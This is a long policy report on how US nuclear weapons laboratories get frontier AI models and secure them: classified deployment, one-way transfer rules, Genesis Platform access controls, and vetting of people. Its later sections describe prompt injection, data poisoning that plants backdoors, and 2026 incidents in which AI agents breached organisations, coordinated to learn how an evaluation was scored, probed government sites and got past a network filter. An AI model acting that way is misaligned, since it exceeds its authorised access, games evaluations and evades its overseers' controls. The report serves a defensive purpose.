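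According to FedScoop's *NNSA taps AWS for $10M Genesis Mission pilot*, NNSA started with a pilot, the "AWS Genesis Demonstrator", around the beginning of 2026. Its Weapons Activities office provided $10 million, part of a $30 million contract expected to run until 2027. A spokesperson said the pilot would test core AI concepts quickly in a secure, classified cloud and inform the design of the wider programme. AWS gave no further details.

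The pilot began about six months before NNSA announced the enterprise authorisation, so it must have run under a narrower permission or without S/RD. NNSA has not said which. It has also not published the pilot's results, so outsiders can't tell whether the Demonstrator influenced the cloud that followed.

### Three ways to give weapons scientists a frontier model

#### Installing a company's weights

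In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. OpenAI said the agreement also involved Microsoft and that researchers at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia would share the model. In May, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an OpenAI representative arrived with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, then a leading model.

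Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 28 August that o3 was running on Venado, which had moved to a classified network "earlier this year". Vox dates the move to August. The laboratory had always planned the move, but it cut off several open science projects. This is partly why Los Alamos planned two more AI supercomputers for summer 2026, Mission for weapons research and Vision for more open work.

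Scientists use the model from their desktop computers, much as the public uses a chatbot. Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand was immediately overwhelming and that he was surprised how quickly people became dependent on it. The model may not have access to all the data. Grider showed the reporter a library of magnetic tapes holding nuclear data too sensitive to keep on an accessible network.

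No model newer than o3 appears to have been announced for Venado, and OpenAI has since referred only to advanced reasoning models. The two organisations have also not explained publicly how they handled safety training. Companies usually train their models to refuse detailed questions about nuclear weapons, but a warhead designer would have little use for a model that refused them.

#### Using a model in a classified cloud

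In this arrangement, a cloud company stores the model's weights in a data centre it runs for the government, and many sites send questions to the same copy. NNSA's new cloud could work this way, but the best public description is of a Pentagon deal. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* sets out the terms OpenAI announced in early 2026. OpenAI supplies models only through the cloud, keeps control of the safety software around them, runs and updates classifiers (programs that flag forbidden uses), and has engineers with security clearances supporting the government.

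The company can therefore check how its customer uses the model, which it can't easily do with a model file on someone else's supercomputer. This is also a drawback for a weapons laboratory, because a classifier that looks for misuse has to read the prompts. Any company employee who examined its alerts would need a clearance and a reason to see the data.

#### Building a model inside NNSA

Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore have built a prototype with federated learning, a way of training one model on data that stays in several places. Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes how each laboratory trains a copy of the model on its own data. Software then averages the three sets of weights and sends the result back for the next round, so the laboratories exchange weights but never datasets.

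Siva Rajamanickam, who leads the project at Sandia, said commercial language models often fall short on NNSA's questions because they were not trained on its specialised data. Si Hammond of NNSA added that the agency will need to train and retrain models on classified datasets. The report does not say that the prototype used classified data.

Federated learning can still expose classified data because a model's weights can leak what it was trained on. Laboratories using classified data would therefore have to exchange weights over a classified network. Once the weights are averaged, a user at Sandia might also get the model to repeat something that only Los Alamos was supposed to know. The three laboratories had to sign a memorandum on data management and weight transfers before they could share anything.

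The table compares the three routes. Where nobody has published the details, the entries follow from the general rules for closed networks.

| | Company weights on Venado | Model in a classified cloud | Model built by NNSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the weights | Los Alamos administrators, unless encryption prevents it; OpenAI has the original | The model company and cleared cloud staff, depending on the contract | Administrators at the three laboratories |
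| Who can see the prompts | The user and authorised laboratory staff | The same people, plus cleared company staff if the company runs safety checks | The user and authorised laboratory staff |
| Who keeps the logs | The laboratory | The cloud operator and NNSA, with a possible copy for the company's cleared team | The laboratories |
| How updates get in | By courier or an approved one-way transfer, as a new set of weights | By the same kind of transfer, but once for all the sites | Through new training inside the network; outside software still has to come in |
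| How results get out | Classification review, then a controlled transfer | The same | The same |

NNSA's own model would in principle give the government the most control, but it would be the hardest to keep near the frontier because companies spend far more on training. Installing company weights is a sensible compromise for the most sensitive work. A shared cloud suits tasks that every site needs, if NNSA decides in advance which company staff may read the logs.

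### Why data goes in more easily than it comes out

In 1973, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the research organisation MITRE set down rules for computers that hold secrets at several levels. A user may not read information above their level, and a program that has read secret information may not write to a less secret place. Information can therefore move up from unclassified to secret, but it can move down only through a trusted reviewer. Everything written by a model that has read Secret Restricted Data (S/RD) therefore starts out protected as S/RD, even if it contains none.

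Engineers can use hardware to enforce one-way transfer from unclassified to classified computers. A data diode is a fibre-optic link with a light source at the unclassified end and only a detector at the classified end. No data can travel back, not even a message confirming receipt, so the sender adds redundant data to let the receiver repair errors. The main concerns with an incoming file are whether it is the one the sender intended and whether it contains malicious code. Software can check the first exactly and the second fairly well.

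A file leaving a classified computer needs a classification review, which software can't do. The number of rows in an otherwise harmless table of temperatures may identify a weapon part. A dishonest user could hide a sentence in the spacing of a document. After the review, a second person usually checks the transfer, and the laboratory may have to convert a complicated format to plain text so that nothing stays hidden.

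Data can be moved onto a classified computer much faster than it can be reviewed for release. A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each fills a terabyte, which a link of ten gigabits a second could bring in within 14 minutes. A terabyte of plain text is about 330 million pages, and a reviewer who read 200 pages every working day would need more than 6,000 years to clear it. Scientists can therefore get results out sooner by asking the model for short answers.

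Moving files onto a classified network can also bring in malware. In 2008 a worm called agent.btz reached the US military's classified networks from an infected flash drive, and the Pentagon temporarily banned flash drives. A closed network makes it harder for a worm to send secrets out, but the worm can still damage the work inside it.

In 2006, police searching a mobile home found classified weapons documents from Los Alamos. An archivist working for a subcontractor had been scanning old records and had taken some home on paper and on a flash drive. Nobody at the laboratory had noticed the loss until the police found the documents. DOE's inspector general found open ports on machines where the laboratory should have blocked them. The plan to digitise eight decades of nuclear records will give many more people similar work scanning records.

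### Following one update to a classified user

Suppose the laboratory with the casting records already runs a company's model on its own classified computer, and the company releases a better version on 1 March. The dates are invented, but the steps follow from the rules above.

The company sends the weights, the software that runs them, release notes and a cryptographic hash. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single bit of the file. Laboratory staff put everything on an isolated, unclassified machine and check the hash. They refuse weights in pickle, a common Python format, and ask for a format that stores only numbers, because loading a pickle file can run hidden code. Then they test the model on commercial castings, which involve no secrets.

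By 15 March the laboratory has a copy of the model it is willing to use. A security officer then decides whether the existing authorisation covers it. New weights that do the same job as the old ones may count as a routine change. If the new version can also run programs or act as an agent, the authorising official should review the authorisation, because the assessors have not examined those abilities. A laboratory in a hurry could easily get this wrong, since both kinds of change may appear as upgrades in the release notes.

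On 16 March a courier carries the file across on a new drive. Once someone connects it to the classified machine, the laboratory treats the drive as S/RD and does not send it back. Staff check the file's fingerprint again against a copy they brought in on paper. A match proves that nobody changed the file on the way, but not that the company's training data was clean or that nobody at the company planted a hidden behaviour in the model.

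The team spends the next two weeks testing the model with questions about old weapon parts whose cooling behaviour the team already knows. The company never sees this test. Ten users try the model first, and the old weights stay on disk in case the new ones are worse. On 13 April, six weeks after the release, the model becomes available to everyone with permission to use it.

A metallurgist using a model on a classified computer might notice that it gets a change in an alloy's crystal structure wrong. Her prompt is classified, so she can't send it to the company that made the model, as she would with an ordinary product. She has to find an unclassified question that produces the same mistake and have a reviewer clear it before she sends it. If no such question exists, the laboratory must correct the model itself or warn its users. The company may never learn about the errors that matter most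 to weapons scientists.

Deployment on Venado was slower than in this example, though it was a first installation. OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025 and delivered the weights in May. Los Alamos announced the model's use on the classified network at the end of August.

### Keeping pace, and what it costs

NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, thinks delays like these are the larger danger. According to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*, he said on the day of the cloud announcement that NNSA had been the leading customer for high-performance computing for 30 years because it had to model thermonuclear explosions. But in AI, he said, industry spends far more than the government, which "can no longer set the pace". He compared the technology to a river, with industry in the middle, where the current is fastest. In his view, an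 agency that builds its own isolated system drifts towards the bank and ends up with outdated technology. He wants to abandon five-to-seven-year procurement cycles and get AI the way agencies get other cloud services.

Williams is surely right about procurement, because a model bought on a seven-year cycle would be useless by the time it arrived. But buying faster doesn't require every site to share one system, and he says little about what happens when a shared system fails.

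As a rough illustration, suppose any one system has a 5% chance each year of a serious breach. With eight separate systems whose failures are unrelated, the chance of at least one breach is about one in three, but an intruder who breaks into one gets only that site's data. With a single shared system, the chance falls to 5%, but the intruder may reach all eight sites at once. Expected losses are the same if each site holds different secrets of equal value. If every site holds copies of the same secrets, sharing is safer, because breaching any one of the separate systems would expose them all. If the aim is to keep the weapons complex working during an attack, separation is safer. Real sites buy much of the same software, so their failures are related and separation protects them less than in this example. NNSA's internal boundaries could limit the damage in a shared cloud, but outsiders can't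 judge how well they work.

The laboratories already depend on AI suppliers. In July 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced that Livermore would offer its AI model Claude to about 10,000 scientists and staff. On 27 February 2026, during a dispute over how the Pentagon could use Claude, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies already using it had six months to phase it out. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) listed Livermore and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory among the places affected. The government's central purchasing agency ended its agreement with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk.

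An NNSA spokesperson told Salem (2026) that DOE was reviewing all its contracts and uses of Anthropic technology (*Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). On 3 March, Berkeley posted a notice about Claude "in light of recent federal direction" (Van Every 2026, *Anthropic/Claude Usage Update*). On 26 March, a federal judge, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the measures. DOE posted the *Preliminary Injunction Order* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on its website, which suggests it thought the ruling mattered to its laboratories. The Pentagon's technology chief nevertheless maintained that the ban still stood (Breaking Defense, *Judge grants Anthropic preliminary injunction but Pentagon CTO says ban still stands*).

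The order disrupted planning, but there is no public evidence that a DOE laboratory switched Claude off because of it. Berkeley Lab's *Cloud Provider Terms of Service* still listed Claude models in mid-2026, on a service not cleared even for controlled unclassified information. No report has described a classified DOE system losing a model. The known classified use of Claude at NNSA was a 2024 test in which the agency's specialists examined an earlier version in a top secret environment to see whether it would help people make weapons.

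A second order, issued by the Commerce Department on 12 June, barred foreign nationals, including those inside the United States, from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic responded by disabling both models altogether. A laboratory using either would have lost access overnight, even if all its staff were US citizens. The government lifted the restrictions within weeks, according to Newsday, but Mythos 5 returned only for a select group of government-approved US organisations.

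Laboratories may also depend on a company without dealing with it directly. Berkeley gets some Claude models through AWS, under a contract held by a reseller. FedScoop pointed out that federal inventories may list such tools under the cloud provider's name without mentioning Claude. That would make a banned model harder to find and remove.

The three ways of supplying a model differ most in who can withdraw it. OpenAI couldn't remotely switch off the copy of o3 on Venado, because the machine has no connection to the wider internet, but a president could order Los Alamos to stop using it. With a cloud model, the company or the cloud operator could also cut off access. No supplier could withdraw a model that NNSA trained itself, although the model would still need commercial chips and, in the present prototype, open-source software from Nvidia and Meta.

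NNSA could reduce the risk cheaply by storing a second supplier's model weights on a classified machine, under a contract that lets it keep using them during a dispute. It would also have to use the second model for real work occasionally. Otherwise the Los Alamos scientists who quickly came to depend on o3 would not know how good the replacement was until they needed it.

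## Defending the shared, unclassified side against intrusion

Most researchers on Genesis projects will never use a classified computer. They will connect over the internet, from a university or company office, to the American Science Cloud, the unclassified service that hosts the Platform's models and data. Because the service exists to let outsiders in, DOE can't protect it with armed couriers and one-way links. DOE has to verify users' identities, limit what they can do and notice when something goes wrong.

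### What a user gets

DOE demonstrated the Platform in a recorded video at the July 2026 summit. According to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*, a user signs on once, picks a commercial model, generates a key and starts work without waiting for procurement. The Platform will also offer laboratory datasets, agents that run simulations, and tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to software and data. Users can build and connect their own tools.

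The keys are for the Model Access Gateway. A researcher's software sends the gateway a prompt and a key, and the gateway passes the prompt to the chosen model. American Science Cloud's *Model Access Gateway (MAG)* describes a service that offers language models, embedding models (which turn text into numbers so that software can search it by meaning), MCP servers, a chat page and a basic agent builder.

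So far DOE has let in only some of the award winners. American Science Cloud's *Getting Started* limits access to Phase I teams, mostly small groups, whose leaders have filled in a questionnaire and received approval. The gateway's page lists agent workflows and data discovery as planned but not yet active, although American Science Cloud's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists them as if they already worked. Researchers can already use agents, though, with setup cards that DOE publishes for Claude Code and Codex CLI, two coding agents that run on the researcher's own computer and use the gateway only to reach a model. Much of what such an agent does therefore happens on a machine that DOE doesn't control.

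### Checking who is logging in

With federated single sign-on, a user's home institution checks the password and vouches for the user to the Platform. A laboratory can then cut off a departing scientist by closing one account, but the Platform inherits the weaknesses of every institution it trusts. NERSC's *Federated Identity* says that the supercomputing centre at Berkeley matches the outside login to an internal account and gives the user the same access rights with either login. Someone who steals the home login therefore gets all of the user's access rights at the centre.

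DOE wants any partner, including a private company, to be able to sign on this way, but the accepted list covers only DOE itself and eight of its laboratories. Some of them use their own login services and others use a departmental one called OneID. The list includes no universities, although universities lead most of the projects DOE named in July. University staff have to apply for a separate American Science Cloud account with a password of at least 16 characters. The instructions don't mention a second proof of identity, such as a hardware key, which federal systems normally require, so users may be asked for one later.

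When a Platform account is separate from the user's university account, a thief with the university password can't use it to log in to the Platform unless the owner used the same password for both. But a university that expels a student or discovers a theft can't close the Platform account itself. It has to know that the account exists and tell someone who can close it.

Two people have to approve each new user. A reviewer accepts the account application, and then the project's principal investigator (its scientific leader) or a deputy accepts the person into the project. The leader can recognise a colleague's name but cannot easily tell whether that colleague submitted the application. The leader's account is more useful to an intruder than a student's because it can admit other people.

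In May 2020, intruders used stolen academic logins to enter several supercomputers at European computing centres. The login checks worked as designed but let the intruders in because the credentials were genuine. The operators of ARCHER, Britain's national supercomputer in Edinburgh, took it offline and made every user replace their passwords and keys.

### Limiting what a key can do

A personal access token is a string of characters that software uses in place of a password. The gateway can check the token but not who is using it. The Department of Energy's *Claude Code Setup Reference Card* (2026) and *Codex CLI* (2026) both tell researchers to put the token in their shell profile, a settings file that the computer reads when they open a terminal. Programs started from that terminal, including the agent and the commands it runs, can then read the token.

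That conflicts with DOE's own security rules for Genesis teams. DOE's *AI Security and Safety* tells teams to ensure that an agent's sandbox (the restricted space it runs in) can't read the surrounding environment, the home directory or credential files. A researcher who follows only the setup cards will break this rule on the first day. Both cards warn against putting tokens in shared code, which is the more common accident. DOE could remove the conflict by supplying a small local program that holds the token and forwards requests, so that the agent never has access to the token.

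Some limits already exist. The Department of Energy's guide to AI tools notes that the available models differ by project. The Codex card also points to a script that tries every model a key can reach. A team should run it before giving the key to an agent, because researchers tend to remember only the model they asked for. The cards don't state how long a token lasts.

DOE advises teams to assume that a coding agent will read or write to any file it can find. Prompting the agent never to delete anything doesn't help much, because the model may misread or lose track of the instruction. The operating system, database or gateway has to block the deletion. DOE recommends starting with read-only access, blocking network connections that the task doesn't need, and giving each agent its own identity where possible, so that staff can trace its actions and revoke its access separately.

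DOE wants a person to approve each of the riskiest actions, including overwriting shared data, installing software, submitting large computing jobs, emailing outsiders and changing equipment settings. The approval screen has to show the exact action and its parameters. This safeguard weakens quickly as requests add up. If an agent asks for 300 approvals a day and each takes a minute to read properly, the reviewer spends five hours a day on them, and most people would start approving without reading. DOE's answer is to tighten the agent's permissions until few actions need approval.

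Laboratory equipment needs protection that works even if the defenses against intrusion fail. DOE tells teams to keep emergency stops and safety limits in hardware, or in control logic that the AI system can't change, and to try new workflows in simulation first. An operator must be able to take manual control at any time.

### Keeping projects apart

The American Science Cloud allocates resources to projects, and people get access to them by joining a project. A member of the fusion project should not be able to see anything in the casting project. Before sharing a workflow, a team is supposed to test that the workflow refuses access to other projects' data, can't call forbidden tools and can't turn read access into write access. The team should repeat these tests after any material change to the model, tools or permissions.

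The separation between projects is weaker when people belong to several of them. An agent started for one project can reach the files of another if the same account has access to both. Connections between laboratories extend the problem. The Department of Energy's *Globus Tools* (2026) describes a service for Genesis teams that moves data and runs functions on remote machines, and it is available at most DOE laboratories. A scientist with storage at three sites may have one login that reaches all of them.

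Companies have asked for stronger separation. In its *Webinar Q&A*, American Science Cloud promised secure enclaves in which data providers control who uses their data and where it goes. No public description of a working enclave has turned up. The Department of Energy has also set up a single infrastructure team that spans the open laboratories and NNSA's sites and aims to work in open, restricted and classified environments. That should save effort, but a mistake in shared software could then appear on both sides of the classification boundary.

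Separation has limited a serious intrusion at DOE before. In 2020 Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' widely used network management software. DOE found the code on its systems and said it had reached only business networks and had not affected national security functions.

The SolarWinds victims were compromised by installing an update promptly. DOE tells teams to pin the version of each third-party tool, server and plug-in, and to review it again before updating. Yet the recommended installer for Claude Code updates the program automatically in the background. Waiting is also risky when an update repairs a flaw that intruders are already using. A central team could check each release within a day or two and then push it to everyone, which would be better than asking 297 projects to judge for themselves.

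### Logs and attack tests

A log has to let an investigator reconstruct what happened. DOE's list of what to record includes the model and its version, the prompts, the source of each dataset, the time of every action, and every approval or refusal. Teams should leave out passwords and unrestricted copies of sensitive prompts, because a log containing them would be an attractive target for theft. They also have to name someone to read the logs and decide which events raise an alarm, such as a connection to an unexpected address. Monitoring users for signs of disloyalty uses similar records but raises different questions.

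Teams then attack their own systems. In FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (February 2026), Gil said that everything the mission builds has had a red team, which attacks, and a blue team, which defends, "from day one". He said he had seen this in demonstrations the previous week and that DOE would use the most powerful AI available for both roles.

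The public evidence for this comes mostly from Gil's own statements. DOE has released no results, and FedScoop's account of the July video describes what the Platform can do but mentions no attack on it. In April, *CESER, Lawrence Livermore National Lab Unveil AI Cybersecurity Testbed* (Edwards, 2026) described the nearest thing to a public facility. Users upload AI models meant for running the electricity grid, and the testbed measures how likely the models are to misbehave or expose data under attack. It doesn't test the Platform. In October, according to ExecutiveGov (2026), DOE published Genesis Agent Skills, a free package that helps coding agents review software for safety. Because DOE invites users to contribute improvements, teams should check the package before each update, as they would other outside software.

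DOE has good reason to keep unrepaired flaws secret. Once it had fixed them, it could still publish summary figures on how many attacks got in, how long the defenders took to notice, and how long the repairs took. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell whether an exercise was demanding or staged.

In its advice on testing, DOE names three open-source programs and warns that one of them, Promptfoo, by default sends usage data to its maker and generates attack content through a service the maker hosts. A team using it to check for leaks could therefore leak information through the test. Because OpenAI bought Promptfoo in 2026, DOE suggests that teams evaluating OpenAI's models also use an independent tool.

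### The SharePoint breach of July 2025

The intruders who entered NNSA's network in July 2025 used a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents, on servers that organisations ran themselves. The flaw let outsiders run programs on the server without logging in, so none of the checks at the login page would have stopped them. According to ProPublica, the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, warned that intruders could read all of a server's SharePoint content, including its file systems and internal configuration.

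*Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says* (Salem, 2025) reports that Microsoft traced the exploitation back to 7 July and named three Chinese groups: Linen Typhoon, Violet Typhoon and Storm-2603. DOE said the exploitation began affecting its systems on 18 July. Microsoft's first fix, released on 8 July, didn't fully close the hole, and emergency updates followed about two weeks later. NNSA was one of hundreds of organisations affected.

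DOE told Reuters, in a statement carried by The Jerusalem Post, that a "very small number" of its systems were affected and that it was restoring them. It attributed the limited impact to its wide use of Microsoft's cloud service, which the flaw did not affect, as Quartz also reported. Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) cited an unnamed person who said that other parts of the department had been compromised too. A DOE spokesman told ProPublica that the department knew of no compromise of sensitive or classified information. DOE made all these statements within a few weeks of the breach, and no fuller account of what the intruders read has been found.

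A statement that "we know of no" loss is strong evidence that nothing was taken only if the servers kept good logs where the intruders couldn't alter them. Without such logs, it is weak evidence. The breach supports DOE's preference for cloud services that the supplier patches centrally. It also shows why weapon designs should be kept off document servers on office networks, so that intruders who get past the first defence don't find them there.

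Organisations had to replace their servers' cryptographic keys as well as fix the flaw, because intruders could copy the keys and use them to return after the update. Gateway tokens need replacing for the same reason. Under DOE's instructions, Genesis teams must first stop the workflow by a route that doesn't depend on the AI model, such as killing the process or disabling its account. They then isolate whatever the workflow touched, revoke exposed credentials, preserve the evidence and report the event. The workflow may not restart until someone has reviewed the cause and the correction.

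In April 2011, an email that appeared to come from the personnel department at Oak Ridge National Laboratory fooled 57 employees into following a link, and two computers became infected. When staff saw data leaving, they couldn't stop just one workflow, so they cut off the whole laboratory's internet access. DOE couldn't easily do that to the American Science Cloud, because disconnecting it would halt work at hundreds of institutions.

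### What auditors have found

In September 2022, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on whether NNSA had adopted six basic cybersecurity practices, such as assigning responsibility for cyber risk and monitoring systems continuously. NNSA had fully adopted four of them on its ordinary computer systems but none on its operational technology, the computers that control machinery and buildings. GAO made nine recommendations.

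GAO found that NNSA required the companies that run its sites to oversee their subcontractors' cybersecurity, but three of the seven didn't think their contracts made them responsible for it. This bears directly on the Platform, which has hundreds of partners. GAO's findings predate the Platform, and NNSA may have closed many of the gaps since, so they are more useful as a list of things to check than as a description of NNSA today.

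DOE's inspector general reviews the department's unclassified systems every year and has repeatedly reported the same kinds of weakness, including missing security updates and poor access control. Weaknesses like these contributed to a breach in July 2013, when intruders took personal details of more than 104,000 people from a DOE personnel database. The inspector general found that the department had left known flaws unrepaired and had used Social Security numbers to identify people when it didn't need to.

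Staff can also put secrets on the unclassified side by mistake. The Department of Energy's *Notice of Intent to Investigate, Mission Support and Test Services, LLC* (2025) concerns classified information processed on unapproved systems at a laboratory in Santa Barbara, California, belonging to NNSA's Nevada sites. The notice opened an investigation and made no finding of fault.

DOE's general policy on generative AI fills fewer of these gaps than its title suggests. DOE issued it on 29 December, a month after the executive order, and exempted AI used for basic or applied research, which covers most of Genesis teams' work (Department of Energy, 2025). Existing cybersecurity orders still apply to those teams. For models that are open-source or built in-house, another DOE version of the policy requires a senior security official to approve an assessment as rigorous as an ordinary authorisation.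 DOE also posts a copy of the policy labelled as an archive, so a newer version may have replaced this one.

### Hidden instructions and poisoned data

A language model receives both its instructions and its data as text and can confuse the two, whereas an ordinary program keeps them separate. If a supplier's report contains a sentence addressed to the AI system reading it, an agent may obey that sentence as if its user had written it. The intruder can then use the agent's access without needing a password. Berkeley Lab includes this danger, known as prompt injection, in its security rules for programmers.

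Nobody has a filter that reliably removes such instructions. DOE warns teams not to depend on one and asks them to check whether a workflow combines private data, outside content, and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can leak the private data, and removing any one of them prevents that. In the casting project, one agent could read the foundry's confidential records without internet access, while a separate agent without access to the records searches the public literature. If the team needs both in one workflow, a person or an enforced control has to stand between them.

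Poisoned data does its damage earlier, during training. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 malicious documents could plant a hidden behaviour in a language model. The number was roughly the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger models were trained on far more clean text. This undermines the assumption that a large dataset dilutes a small amount of bad material. The planted behaviour was trivial, though. The model produced nonsense when a certain phrase appeared, and the study doesn't show that subtler sabotage is as easy.

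Small changes to its data could also corrupt a surrogate model. Suppose someone with write access shifts the cooling times for one alloy by 3% in both the training data and the test data. The model trains normally and passes its tests, and the foundry discovers the problem when its parts crack. Checking random samples of the data won't reliably catch a few altered records. The better defences are to record who supplied and changed each record, to keep an original copy that nobody can overwrite, and to compare the model with physical measurements that never passed through the shared system.

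Downloaded pretrained models carry the same risk. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory makes staff record a model's source, version and country of origin before they download it. A researcher who can't provide this information has to stop and call a security officer. Following DOE guidance, the lab also bars products of the Chinese company DeepSeek, including open weights, from DOE equipment.

### Protecting weights

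The gateway protects the weights of commercial models fairly well because users can only send questions and receive answers. The weights DOE has to worry about are the ones its own teams train, which are stored as files on laboratory storage. Some of these are meant for publication and don't need to be kept secret.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, provides the usual scale for this problem. It identifies 38 ways an attacker could get at model weights and defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each should stop.

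| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough means of that attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | $1,000 and a few days |
| 2 | A skilled professional looking for easy targets | $10,000 and a few weeks |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate, or an insider | Ten people, $1 million and several months |
| 4 | A leading state's routine operations | 100 people, $10 million and a year |
| 5 | The same state's highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, $1 billion and several years |

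RAND judged that the fifth level could not be achieved at the time. No official standard appears to have replaced the scale. The SL5 Task Force has since worked on detailed requirements for the fifth level, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is writing additions to the federal catalogue of controls for AI systems, including single agents and groups of agents. DOE lists the NIST additions as in development. They would be easier for DOE to adopt because its systems already have to follow the catalogue.

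DOE hasn't said which level the American Science Cloud should meet. A service open to hundreds of institutions would do well to reach the third level. If a foreign intelligence service would spend a year trying to get a model, the model's weights shouldn't be stored where project members can copy them. The laboratory can keep the weights on an isolated machine and let outside partners send questions to the model. It should also cap the number of questions, since a partner with enough answers could train a fair imitation of the model.

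### When an AI company's agents are the intruders

In 2026 AI systems carried out several intrusions while their developers were testing them. OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models, between 11 and 13 July during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It thought their main motive was to learn how the evaluation was scored. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured evaluations.

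In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after agents probed US government sites. It isn't clear whether any of those sites belonged to DOE. OpenAI and Anthropic both supply models that Genesis teams can use. But these incidents occurred in the companies' own tests and training, and there is no public sign that an agent working through the gateway was involved.

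Many researchers download open models from Hugging Face and compare each file's fingerprint with the one published there. An intruder who controls the site could falsify both, so a laboratory should get the fingerprint from the model's developer by another route. DOE describes blocking unexpected outbound connections as one of the most effective protections against data theft, but by OpenAI's account, an agent in training got past a network filter on 20 September and consulted an outside chatbot. A team that relies on such a filter should include it in its attack tests.

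### A stolen university account

A doctoral student on the unclassified side of the casting project works with commercial casting records and also belongs to a second project on turbine alloys. On a Friday night, someone steals her university login. The login doesn't open the Platform, because the university isn't part of the single sign-on federation. It does open her university file storage, which holds a laptop backup containing a gateway token. On Monday at ten, the university notices the theft and resets her password, but this doesn't affect the token.

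The outcome of an intrusion depends partly on how access keys were set up months earlier. In a hypothetical case, a broad key carries all of a user's rights and is accepted by the connected tools, while a narrow key is limited to one agent working on one task.

| | Broad key | Narrow key |
|---|---|---|
| How long it works | 90 days, unless someone revokes it | 12 hours |
| Models | All those open to her projects, up to their full allocations | One, up to $50 a day |
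| Data it can read | Both projects' records, plus her storage at the laboratories | Cooling curves for one alloy |
| Data it can change | Anything she can change | None |
| Where it can send data | Anywhere | Two approved addresses |
| Clean-up | Check every file and result since the backup | Review one night's log |

The short lifetime does little to stop someone from copying the records. If they take up two gigabytes, an ordinary connection of 100 megabits a second copies them in under three minutes, so a 12-hour key would leak them as surely as a 90-day one. Preventing that requires limits on what the key can read and where the data can be sent. A short lifetime helps more against theft of computing time and tampering, which do more harm the longer they continue. With the broad key, the most damaging outcome might be a few altered cooling curves that the project trains on in April.

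Narrow keys can interrupt legitimate work. A simulation that runs for 20 hours will fail overnight if its key expires after 12, and a student who loses a weekend's work will ask for a longer-lasting key or borrow a colleague's. DOE would have to automatically renew keys for jobs that it can see running. Otherwise the strict limits will be relaxed when the first deadline approaches.

Someone also has to link the theft to the student's DOE token, because the university knows about the theft but may not know she has the token. Under DOE's incident steps, she notifies her own institution's reporting office and cybersecurity team. The steps don't include notifying the operators of the American Science Cloud, although the terms of her award may require it. She can have the token revoked within minutes if she remembers it on Monday. Otherwise, the first sign of misuse may be a bill for model use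 that her project leader can't explain.

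## Vetting people and detecting insider threats

If the doctoral student on the casting project had copied the records herself, no login check would have found anything wrong, because she has her own password and permission to read the files. DOE can reduce this risk only by choosing carefully whom it lets in and by noticing when someone it trusted starts to behave differently. Its laboratories have several overlapping procedures for this, most of which DOE wrote for people who come to work at a fenced site.

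| Procedure | Who decides | Main evidence | How often DOE looks again | How a person can contest the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L or Q clearance | DOE personnel security officials | Questionnaire, interviews, police and credit records | Continuous automated checks | Hearing before an administrative judge, then an appeal panel |
| Human Reliability Program | The senior federal manager at the site, or a deputy | Supervisor's review, medical and psychological assessment, drug and alcohol tests, security file | Every year | Reconsideration by the manager, or a hearing and then an Under Secretary |
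| Foreign nationals' unclassified access | An approving official at the site, or headquarters for some countries | Passport, visa, CV, purpose of the visit, counterintelligence checks | When the approval expires or the work changes | No hearing comparable to the one for clearances |
| Foreign talent programme rules | The laboratory and DOE for staff, DOE for award applicants | Disclosures, signed certifications, public records | When circumstances change | Ordinary employment procedures for staff, nothing for applicants |
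| Insider threat programme | DOE's central analysis office and working groups at each site | Colleagues' reports, computer logs, personnel records | Continuously | No appeal against a referral, only against any action that follows |

### Clearances and the need to know

DOE's L clearance covers Confidential Restricted Data and other classified information up to Secret. Its Q clearance covers Restricted Data up to Top Secret, so anyone who works with the S/RD casting records needs a Q. With rare exceptions, only US citizens can hold either.

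The applicant fills in a long questionnaire about jobs, addresses, relatives abroad, debts, drug use and arrests. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which investigates for most of the government, compares the answers with official records and, for a Q clearance, interviews people who know the applicant. A DOE official then judges the file against 13 government-wide guidelines. The official considers how serious each concern is, how long ago it arose and whether the person has dealt with it, so an old debt or a foreign spouse does not automatically disqualify anyone. If doubt remains, the official resolves it in favour of national security.

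Investigators used to repeat the full background investigation every five years for a Q clearance and every ten for an L. The government is replacing that cycle with continuous vetting, in which software checks criminal, financial and travel records and alerts an official to possible problems. Clearance holders must also report arrests, foreign travel and close foreign contacts themselves.

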